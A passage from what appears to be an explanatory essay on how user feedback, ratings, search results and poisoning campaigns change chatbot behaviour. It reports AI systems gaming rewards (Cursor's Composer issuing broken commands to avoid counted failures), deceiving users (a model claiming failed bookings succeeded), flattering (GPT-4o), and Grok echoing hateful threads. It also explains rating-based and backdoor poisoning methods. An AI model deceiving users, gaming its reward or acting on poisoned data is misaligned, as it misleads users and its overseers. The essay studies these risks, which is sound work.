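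Ju and colleagues also tried their approach on 527 messages that real people had sent to BlenderBot 3. Scoring users as well as messages again identified poor messages better than scoring messages alone. But this tested only detection, and the mix of trolls may be different elsewhere. The researchers cite Tay and XiaoIce as evidence that this mix varies between deployments.

When Xu and colleagues removed unreliable users from BlenderBot's feedback, the accuracy of the reward model trained on it rose only slightly, from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 judgements by paid workers, instead of 94,428 reactions from the public, raised it to 88.8%. This comparison somewhat favours the paid workers, because other paid workers supplied the correct answers for the test. Still, a smaller set of careful labels seems to have helped more than filtering a large set of casual feedback. Filtering may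 have helped little partly because there was less sabotage to remove than the researchers had feared. Even people in adversarial conversations often gave honest feedback on the bot's replies.

### Learning from the next message

Later research uses signals that users don't know they are giving. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training a model on whatever a user writes after receiving an answer, without ratings or a separate reward model.

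In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model says yes but adds a few more words, and the user objects. The training method then gives the same model the original question together with the objection, and recalculates the probability of each word in its old answer. Words that become less likely get a negative score, and words that become more likely get a positive one. If the probability of an unnecessary word falls from 0.5 to 0.1, its score is the logarithm of 0.1/0.5, or about −1.6. Training adjusts the weights according to these scores, so that next time the model gives the shorter answer without the objection. If the user had changed the subject instead, the probabilities would hardly have moved and the model would have learned almost nothing.

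The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations. The gains were mostly modest. Qwen3-8B, for example, went from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test of answer quality and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions. Adapting to a single person was much faster. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the adapted model beat the original more than 85% of the time by that user's standards. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model's answers soon changed to match.

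That flexibility is desirable in a personal assistant, but it would be alarming in a model that everyone shares. According to the paper's mathematics, under idealised assumptions, the method makes the model pursue the hidden preferences of whoever is talking to it. The calculation does not account for other users or for people who never complain.

Suppose the father in the earlier example had answered the refusal with "stop lecturing me and give me the number". If the model would still refuse after reading this, its probabilities barely change, so its existing norms limit what it learns from the complaint. If the complaint makes it even slightly less likely to refuse, the words of the refusal permanently lose some probability. The next angry parent then meets a model that is slightly more likely to comply. Nobody has tested how far this would go with a large crowd and a shared model.

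Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer the model over time by rewarding evasive, misleading or rule-breaking answers, and that their method can't by itself tell well-meant feedback from hostile feedback. They suggest giving the model a set of principles for interpreting feedback, but leave that idea for later work.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, address the related problem that one message often contains several requests that shouldn't all have the same effect. Their system splits each message into parts and has the model sort them. A correction of a factual error changes the model's default behaviour, because any good answer to the question would need it. A request for a kitchen analogy is a matter of taste, so a separate component learns when such a refinement is appropriate. An unrelated request for a poem changes nothing.

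When they applied this to real feedback with Qwen3-8B, only 19% of the parts justified a change to the default, while 43% were optional refinements and 38% gave no reliable reason to change anything. If those proportions are roughly right, a developer who treats every complaint as a correction will mostly turn individual tastes into rules for everyone.

The sorting would handle part of the father's complaint well, since a dead phone number is plainly an error. However, Li and colleagues designed it to handle muddled feedback, not deception. Because the model does the sorting, a false correction that it classifies as valid would directly change its default behaviour.

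### Learning during the chat

With test-time learning, a model changes without waiting for a reaction. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines a version in which the model answers a message and then adjusts a small set of additional weights so that it would have predicted the words of that message better. This is meant to help the model adapt to an unfamiliar subject or vocabulary. But the update makes the user's text more probable whether the message is good or bad, which is close to what people imagine happened to Tay.

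Feng and colleagues found that attacks on four models succeeded 13 percentage points more often on average when the models kept learning during a chat than when they were frozen. They conclude that this kind of learning needs its own safeguards, which should check a message before the model learns from it.

In their set-up, the service discards the added weights when the session ends. An attacker can weaken the model's norms in their own conversation, and may obtain something harmful that way, but the next user starts with the original model. Merging those weights into the shared model would remove that protection. Cursor's rapid updates reach every user, but they depend on signals such as kept edits, which are harder to fake in bulk than chat messages.

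## User ratings as a training signal

Users can give a thumbs-up in a second, without explaining why. Training on millions of these ratings makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers users rate highly, which are usually but not always good. The model can therefore drift away from its written norms even if every user rates honestly. People can also use ratings to change a model's behavior deliberately, and their ratings count as much as anyone else's unless the developer filters them out.

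### How an approval score changes the winner

In the earlier example of weighted rewards, moving weight from accuracy to popularity was enough to favour flattery. Adding a new score to the total can also favour flattery, even if the developer doesn't change the old score.

Suppose a man shows a chatbot his plan to give up his job and open a café, and the sums in the plan don't work. A candid reply points this out and scores 0.8 for quality. A flattering reply praises his courage, mentions the sums in passing and scores 0.7. On quality alone, the candid reply wins. Now the developer adds a prediction of how much the user will approve, which is 0.3 for the candid reply and 0.9 for the flattering one, and gives it a weight of 0.3:

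- Candid: 0.8 + (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.89
- Flattering: 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.9) = 0.97

With a weight of 0.1 on approval, the candid reply would still have scored higher, 0.83 to 0.79. The other reply scores higher once the weight exceeds about 0.17, which is the gap in quality (0.1) divided by the gap in approval (0.6).

The closer two replies are in quality, the less weight user approval needs to decide between them. If their quality scores differ by only 0.01, a weight of 0.02 is enough. A scorer can easily tell correct arithmetic from incorrect, but it has much less basis for ranking answers about whether to forgive a brother or who is to blame for a war. A weight too small to harm a model's arithmetic can therefore still determine which opinions it gives.

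Meta has tried adding an approval score to a live chatbot. Users of Meta AI can leave a heart on a reply, and about one reply in 1,000 gets one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a classifier to predict which replies would earn a heart and used its predictions as a reward. They made three versions of a Llama model, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and varied only the weight on hearts. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the weights balanced the rewards across the training as a whole, whereas in the café example the balance was struck within each reply. They then randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

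| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to about 128. It came with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score and a lower safety score.

People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. As a result, the version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye at every turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Hearts were a poor measure of a good reply, even though the classifier predicted them well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts users gave.

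The classifier also gave justified refusals low scores, because users rarely react to them with a heart. Han and colleagues tried filtering such examples out of its training data, but saw little improvement, so they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. The father's question about paracetamol involved the same bias against cautious answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had the same problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

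The company then ran A/B tests, which compare two versions on separate groups of people, with a small number of users. The tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use, and the new model did well. According to The Decoder, which summarised a New York Times investigation, a version known inside the company as HH won because its users came back more often. But a model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, so a good result can confirm that the training worked without showing that approval was the right thing to train for.

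OpenAI says expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", though none explicitly flagged sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder reports that the team responsible for the model's behaviour warned that HH was too sycophantic, and that management released it anyway to improve engagement. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both the company gave more weight to its metrics than to its testers' judgement. OpenAI also had no sycophancy test among its required pre-release checks, so the testers had no score to weigh against the A/B results.

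OpenAI rolled out the update over 24 and 25 April, and complaints followed quickly. *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) reports that when a Reddit user told ChatGPT he was going to stop taking his medication, it answered, "I am so proud of you". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*).

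The company watched early usage and feedback for two days. Late on Sunday 27 April it made the prompt change described earlier, and on Monday it started the rollback, which it spread over about a day to avoid new faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old model back by Tuesday and that paying users were due to get it later that day. The rollback did not fully solve the problem, because the old model had problems with sycophancy too.

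Public reaction therefore helped cause the fault and then helped end it. Users approved of the model in tests but complained within days of its release. OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. One flattering answer is pleasant, but after fifty a user may doubt the praise. The people who complained may also have been different from those who gave the thumbs-up. Either way, users could explain what was wrong in a written complaint, which a rating did not let them do.

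Some of the warnings looked like praise. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, describes a surge of puzzling emails to Altman and other leaders in March from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. A tally of positive and negative feedback would have counted those emails as positive. The Times later identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases involve ChatGPT in general, not only an update that was live for a few days.

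It is still uncertain how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It hasn't published the weight it gave the new reward or a comparison with a model trained without that reward. The episode is strong evidence that a bad model can pass testing because people like it, but weaker evidence of how much the thumbs-up reward alone changed the model.

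Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help with flattery that users tire of but would do less about flattery they continue to enjoy. Some users liked GPT-4o's warmth enough to campaign for the model when the company later withdrew it.

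### Flattering only the users who reward it

Five months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, described a kind of drift that is much harder to notice. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, talk to users simulated by other language models, trained it on those users' ratings, and repeated the cycle several times.

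In one setting, users described a temptation such as drug use and approved of replies that encouraged it, so the model learned to do so. In another, users asked for a booking and could not see that the booking tool had failed. Because they disliked hearing about errors, the model learned to say that the booking had gone through.

Not everyone rewards bad advice, so the researchers repeated the first experiment with only a small minority of susceptible users. Suppose 98 users in 100 approve of honest advice and two approve of encouragement. A model that is honest with everyone gets 98 approvals, and one that encourages everyone gets two. A model that gives each group the response it approves of gets all 100, so training favours doing this whenever the conversation contains a clue about which group the user belongs to. In the experiment, with 2% of users susceptible, the model learned to give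 them harmful encouragement while treating the other 98% normally.

This kind of behaviour doesn't show up in average scores. When Williams and colleagues gave the model standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it scored the same as it had before the training. The remedies they tried had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the training material. Using another model to veto harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task it stopped the lies and led to a subtler problem, in which the model began talking users out of their trips.

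These were simulations with a small model, in situations the researchers had picked because they expected problems. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) later studied real users in *Who's in Charge?*, using more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated. They looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, or in which someone handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the model. In all these categories, conversations that a classifier marked as moderate or severe had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

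Ratings depended on whether users noticed the harm. They were well below average when users showed signs of regret after acting on the model's advice or adopting its judgement. They were still above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because a false belief feels true to the person who holds it. Ratings can correct a model for harms that people recognise, but may reward it for harms they don't.

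The finding is limited because it includes only people who chose to rate, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better reply. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, even the most common severe problem, the risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000. Sharma and colleagues then tested a standard preference model, which scores answers during training, on 360 prompts written to invite harmful answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't change the rate of harmful ones much. That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but it means that ordinary preference tuning doesn't fix the problem either.

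People prefer flattery more in some contexts than in others. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three public collections of human preferences and took account of whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The pressure to agree varied with the subject and with the instructions given to the raters. A developer who penalised all agreement would therefore make many answers worse. It would be better to identify the subjects on which people prefer less accurate answers.

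### Cursor's argument that users catch cheating

Cursor's coding models are the best case for training on user behaviour. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains the model's reward with a simplified example. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore maximises its expected reward by showing a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance.

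The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had far fewer bad ones to dismiss. The reward closely matched what programmers wanted, and training on it worked.

Composer, which carries out larger coding tasks, has the five-hour cycle described earlier. In A/B tests, training on user behaviour increased the share of its edits that stayed in the user's code by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13% and cut waiting time by 10.3%. These improvements are modest, but Cursor can repeat the cycle several times a day.

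Composer also found two ways to game its reward. Cursor used to discard examples in which Composer got a tool command wrong, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating broken commands as failures. Composer also learned, as described earlier, to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions.

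Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model has more opportunities to cheat in a live product, but argue that it is less likely to get away with it. In a simulation, cheating earns the model a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and notice when it fails, so each attempt to cheat effectively serves as a bug report.

Cursor's own experience only partly supports this. Its staff caught the falling rate of edits through monitoring, and the company doesn't mention any users complaining about it. The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, a large condition that Jackson and colleagues state openly. When that condition holds, a higher reward means a better model by definition, but it doesn't hold in the cases that cause trouble.

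Users can check code independently of how they feel about the answer, because the program either runs or crashes. For most tasks, Composer gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Users have no such check on advice about a marriage. If a chatbot tells a woman that her husband is a narcissist, she may be grateful for years, and her husband cannot rate the answer. The people in Sharma and colleagues' data who had adopted false beliefs were also real users, and their ratings did not reveal the problem.

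Cursor's argument applies to norms only where users can see the fault and would object to it. Users did expose GPT-4o's flattery within days, but mostly through public posts, after the ratings had favored it, and the flattery was so crude that people were sharing it as a joke. Users would have much less to post about if a model became slightly more partisan, or slightly more willing to take their side in a quarrel.

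### Poisoning a model with ordinary ratings

So far, users have changed models without meaning to. In data poisoning, an attacker places chosen examples in the training data to change the model's later behaviour. Most studies of it give the attacker some special access, such as the ability to write the training examples. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) gives only ordinary user access to the attacker, who can write prompts and rate the replies but can't edit a reply, see the training data or change the weights.

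Their main experiments used a method of preference tuning called KTO, which learns from single ratings. For each rated reply, training tries to reduce this quantity, known as the loss:

loss = 1 − σ( f · β · (r − z) ), where r = log( p_new / p_old )

Here f is the rating, +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The reply's probability was p_old before training and is p_new now, so r is positive if the reply has become more likely. The term z measures how far the model as a whole has moved from its starting point, β sets how sensitive the loss is to such changes, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.

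For a reply with a probability of 0.5, with β set to 1 and z to 0 for simplicity, r starts at 0 and the loss at 0.5. If the user gave a thumbs-up, raising the reply's probability to 0.8 reduces the loss to 0.38. If the user gave a thumbs-down, the same change increases the loss to 0.62. Training therefore raises the probability after a thumbs-up and lowers it after a thumbs-down, whether or not the reply is true.

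The attacker can't write the model's replies, so the model has to make a false claim before the attacker can approve it. There is nothing to approve if the model never makes the claim, and approval changes little if it always does. The attack works best when the model makes the claim some of the time, so the researchers used prompts that got it to choose roughly at random between a true statement and a false one, and then approved the false one. This kind of prompting also worked on GPT-5, a much stronger model, which gave the false statement 43% of the time, although the researchers didn't go on to train it.

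The model's preference for the false statement carried over from those odd prompts to plain questions on the same subject, especially when the attacker had included the plain question in the prompt. The table shows the results of training on 2,000 examples, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest were ordinary feedback.

| What the attacker promoted | Chosen in multiple-choice tests | Produced in open-ended answers |
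|---|---|---|
| False claims about an invented animal | 51% to 65%, up from 5% | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Little or no effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The higher figure for the invented animal comes from the prompts that included the plain question. Even when the researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples on financial news with 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false claim 73% of the time. Its general ability hardly changed, so a developer who checked only a standard benchmark would have missed the problem.

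The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one, since people usually ask chatbots open questions. Hillel and colleagues had to poison half of 10,000 examples to get false claims into open-ended answers, and even then only 16% of answers were affected. No campaign could plausibly supply half of a large company's feedback. The models had about seven billion parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots are thought to have. The researchers also did not test a commercial training system, which may have safeguards that outsiders can't see.

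The effect was also much smaller with DPO, which trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. The poisoned choice appeared in 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues describe this as comparable to the KTO results, which is hard to accept when KTO reached 51% to 65%. But an attack on DPO in *DPOison-VL* (2026), which poisoned 8% of the preference data for a small image-and-text model, was still effective after five full passes through the data.

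None of these experiments tried to change a norm such as a refusal or a political stance. Insecure code comes closest because it is a habit rather than a fact, and it was also where the attack worked best in open-ended use. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to teach it a new claim that contradicts what it knows. If so, norms may be easier to change than facts, since a chatbot asked the same borderline question twenty times may sometimes refuse and sometimes answer. People who want fewer refusals could ask such questions without trick prompts, approve the answers and disapprove of the refusals, as a crowd of honest users who dislike refusals would also do.

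### Why a large user base may not dilute a campaign

A few hundred votes could matter even for a chatbot with a very large number of users, because the effect of poisoned data can depend much more on the number of examples than on their share of the total. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data.

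They found the same pattern in later training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether they were mixed with 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. Hillel and colleagues, whose 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones fit this pattern, offer a likely explanation. All the poisoned examples push the model in one direction, while most of the clean ones concern something else and so don't counteract them.

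This result may not carry over to norms, because Souly and colleagues studied hidden triggers, which never appear in ordinary data and so are never contradicted by it. Ordinary users do ask about abortion and immigration, and their ratings may well contradict a campaign's. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data could weaken the effect, and they didn't test whether it would survive the full process of turning a base model into an assistant.

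The theoretical study *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many false preferences an attacker must add to make a model behave in a chosen way. The number depends on the existing data, including how much there is and how well it covers what the attacker wants to change, and on how far the desired behaviour is from the model's starting point. The results assume a simplified model and an attacker who knows everything about the system, so they don't give a figure for a real chatbot, but they show that no fixed number applies in every case.

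The two findings are compatible if other feedback on the same subject is what dilutes a campaign. Suppose a developer collects ten million ratings before its next update, and 300 of them concern what the model calls a disputed border region. A campaign that adds 1,000 ratings on that question supplies 0.01% of all the ratings but 77% of those about the region. The millions of ratings on recipes and spreadsheets do little to offset its effect on the model's wording. The same campaign would have less effect on a subject that thousands of people rate every day.

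The pool of ratings is also much smaller than the number of users suggests. At the rate Meta observed, 100 million replies would receive about 100,000 hearts. If 1,000 campaigners gave ten hearts each, they would account for about 9% of all hearts while receiving only 0.01% of the replies. Developers may then amplify the ratings they have. Han and colleagues increased the share of replies with hearts from 0.1% of real traffic to 10% of their classifier's training data, because a classifier learns little from very rare examples. That was reasonable, but it gives each heart, sincere or not, about 100 times the share of the data it had in real traffic.

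Under some conditions, adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and got one that was used in the nineteenth century but no longer is. At most 10% of the models' answers to Michael on other subjects then sounded as if they came from that century. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which users with other names got modern bird names, the figure rose to between 72% and 77%. Answers to other users stayed mostly normal.

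The likely reason is that the clean examples give the model a contrast. If it trains only on Michael's examples, it can treat the old-fashioned names as part of the task of naming birds. Once it has also seen the task done normally for other people, the name Michael best explains the difference. This kind of poisoning requires an identifying feature that the clean data lacks and a minimum number of poisoned examples. When Clarke and colleagues used 100 instead of 600, the figure was 7.7%.

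The experiments used written examples rather than ratings as training data, so it is unknown whether the same thing happens with thumbs-up data. But in a campaign about one politician, the politician's name is a natural identifying feature, and ordinary users provide the contrast by asking about everyone else. In that case, training a trial model on the suspicious ratings alone wouldn't reliably show whether they were safe, because the effect might appear only after the developer mixed them with the rest.

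A good score also doesn't show that new data is clean. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) built poisoned data that also improved the model's result on a benchmark, which gives a developer a reason to adopt it. They tested 30 combinations of task, method and model, using models with three or four billion parameters. The benchmark score rose in all of them, and the hidden behaviour appeared in at least 82% of the cases meant to trigger it. Their attacker supplies a whole dataset, which a crowd of raters can't do. But the developer has the same incentive that led OpenAI to release its update in April 2025, when the A/B results were good and the objections weren't backed by numbers.

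Filters that look at each user's record, like those tested for BlenderBot, would catch some campaigns, but they are less effective when each account contributes only a little, whether through ratings or messages. Campaigners who otherwise use the chatbot normally would even have good records.

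## Live search results and trending posts

If a chatbot searches the web, people can try to change its answers by publishing something for it to find, without waiting for the next round of training.

### How a post gets into an answer

Suppose a gunman opens fire in a shopping centre at six in the evening, and twenty minutes later someone asks a chatbot who did it. The model can't know this from its training, so it writes a search query. A search engine ranks the matching pages and posts, and the chatbot's software adds the text of the top ten to the question. Seven of the ten name a local asylum seeker, and the name in all seven comes from one stranger's post. At nine the police name someone else, and the search results and the chatbot's answer both change.

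In the meantime, the model may have treated the posts as evidence and named the wrong man. It may also have copied their tone and written about asylum seekers as bitterly as the posters did. If a post contained a command, such as to call the shooting an invasion, the model may have followed it despite any rule against taking orders from fetched text. Naming the wrong man is a factual error, while the bitter tone and the word "invasion" concern the model's norms.

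Popularity affects what the model reads. Search engines tend to favour pages that many other sites link to, so a campaign can push a page up the results by linking to it. A rumour repeated on seven sites can also look like seven separate reports. Both effects matter most for subjects with few other sources. Fifty planted pages about a village of 300 people may fill all of the top ten search results, while the same number about a presidential election would compete with millions of others. Researchers call a subject a data void when reliable sources have published little or nothing about it.

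Almost any news story is a data void for its first hour, which is also when many people ask about it. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, regularly tests ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news. According to The Decoder, the chatbots repeated such claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over that year they gained live web search, and their refusal rate fell from 31% to zero. The share of answers that corrected the claim therefore also rose, from 51% to 65%.

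Among the questions the chatbots did answer, the share of wrong answers rose from 26% to 35%. That may be because the questions they used to refuse were the hardest. The models also changed in other ways during the year, so the comparison doesn't prove that search was responsible. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) quotes NewsGuard's conclusion that the chatbots had become "more prone to amplifying falsehoods during breaking news events".

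### Grok on 8 July 2025

xAI's Grok has an account on X, where users can tag it under a post and get a public reply. The posts in that thread become part of what the model reads before it answers, so a hostile thread can influence it without any web search.

Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes how Grok responded on 8 July after a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok said that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in "extreme leftist activism". When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it chose Adolf Hitler, and it also embraced the name "MechaHitler". xAI paused Grok's replies that evening.

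Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed code that fed into the bot and accidentally restored old instructions. These stayed live for 16 hours and made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts". xAI tested the instructions by removing them selectively and blamed three. The first described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The second required it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its reply. The third required it to answer like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

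According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritize engaging the user over its values and to reinforce whatever leanings it found in the thread, including hate speech. Posts normally have no authority over a model, but here the developer's instructions gave them some. Hateful posts in the thread were enough to set the tone of Grok's replies, even without a hidden command.

Other writers blame a change that xAI made on purpose. Over the preceding weekend, xAI had added instructions to Grok's published system prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. Techdirt's *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X* treats these instructions as the likely trigger. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and that users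 had manipulated it, but The Listener calls the altered prompt a more direct explanation.

xAI's account better explains the timing. The new permission was in place by 6 July, but the trouble came to a head on 8 July, within a day of the code change. The company also kept a version of the permission afterwards. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims but now required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims".

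The rival account better explains the direction of Grok's shift. An instruction to match the tone of a thread should make a bot gentle in gentle threads, yet Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references came without prompting. xAI's edits also affected ordinary political answers. A New York Times test, summarised by The Decoder, found that the updates up to 11 July had moved Grok to the right on more than half the questions.

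The two accounts are compatible, since one of the old instructions xAI blamed allowed Grok to offend politically correct people. Most plausibly, Grok copied the hostility of threads because it was told to match their tone, and the permission to offend made it more likely to do so. Outsiders can't check this because xAI identified the instructions it blamed but gave no figures from its tests.

Read points out in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* that editing a prompt doesn't usually change a chatbot's personality so completely. He mentions speculation that xAI had trained Grok on the replies Musk got in June when he asked X users for "divisive facts" to use in training. According to Czopek, those replies included claims that COVID-19 vaccines had killed millions. Nobody has shown that xAI trained Grok on them, but if it did, public posts also changed the model's weights.

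### Grok 4 searches for itself and its owner

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, and within days users found that asking for its surname could produce the answer "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation. Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the internet for one and found a viral meme about what the earlier version had called itself.

Grok had come to use public reaction as evidence of what it was. The people who spread the meme were mostly mocking or condemning Grok, and they could change it without meaning to. The most widely shared pages about a model can easily come from a scandal, so any chatbot that searches for itself is likely to find accounts of its worst behavior near the top of the results.

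Grok 4 also searched when users asked for its opinion. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes a test in which Willison asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza and Hamas, and used his stance as a source. Others saw it do the same when asked about abortion and immigration. Grok did not search for Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango.

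Nothing in the system prompt told Grok to consult Musk. Willison suggested that the model could identify the company that built it and inferred that it should agree with that company or its owner, an explanation xAI later confirmed in substance. Small changes in wording could prevent this. When users asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok gave a longer answer with arguments on both sides. Because the norm depended on a pronoun, probably nobody at xAI had chosen it. But while it lasted, a single post by Musk could have changed Grok's answer on a disputed question for everyone who asked.

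xAI first added a note to the prompt saying that this wasn't the policy it wanted and that it was working on a fix to the model itself. By 15 July it had told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. For questions about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences, a separate instruction warned that outside sources "cannot be trusted" and told the model to avoid searching.

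The new instruction breaks the loop, but it can also make Grok's answers about its own past behaviour less accurate. Grok can say that it has no surname without searching the web, but it needs a search to report what it posted last week. If a user asked whether Grok had really praised Hitler, the accurate answer was in the news reports that the instruction steered it away from.

### Flooding the web for chatbots to find

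The meme probably spread spontaneously, but some people publish pages for chatbots to find. The best-known example is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. By one estimate it publishes 3.6 million articles a year, although one of its English-language sites averages only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the network probably exists to influence AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models.

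Two tests in spring 2025 reached very different conclusions about whether this works. The text of NewsGuard's audit is in the AI Incident Database's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The other test is an academic study, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*

| | NewsGuard's audit | Alyukov and colleagues |
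|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 prompts, each entered four times in Manchester and four times in Bern |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers repeating or supporting a false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Answers linking to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The results in the bottom row agree much more closely than those in the row above, which suggests that the chatbots found Pravda pages about equally often in both tests and that the tests differed mainly in their prompts and scoring. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim, even if it also urged caution. A third of its prompts also imitated someone trying to produce propaganda, some with instructions for bypassing the chatbot's safeguards. Alyukov and colleagues criticise both choices, and in their own test they counted only answers that supported the claim.

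NewsGuard's figures also don't show that the Pravda network caused most of the false answers. About 151 of the 450 answers repeated a false claim. Only 56 answers linked to a Pravda story, and some of those were debunking it, so at least 95 of the false answers didn't link to the network. Some of these may still have drawn on Pravda pages, because two of the ten chatbots never cite sources.

Alyukov and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt to find out why the links appeared. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, five concerned details so obscure that only Pravda stories covered them, and three concerned false claims that reputable media had widely debunked. The obscure prompts produced 20 of the 34 links, NewsGuard's produced the other 14, and the widely debunked claims produced none in 96 answers. Almost all the links came from Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers conclude that chatbots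 cite these sites because good sources are missing, and find little evidence of successful grooming.

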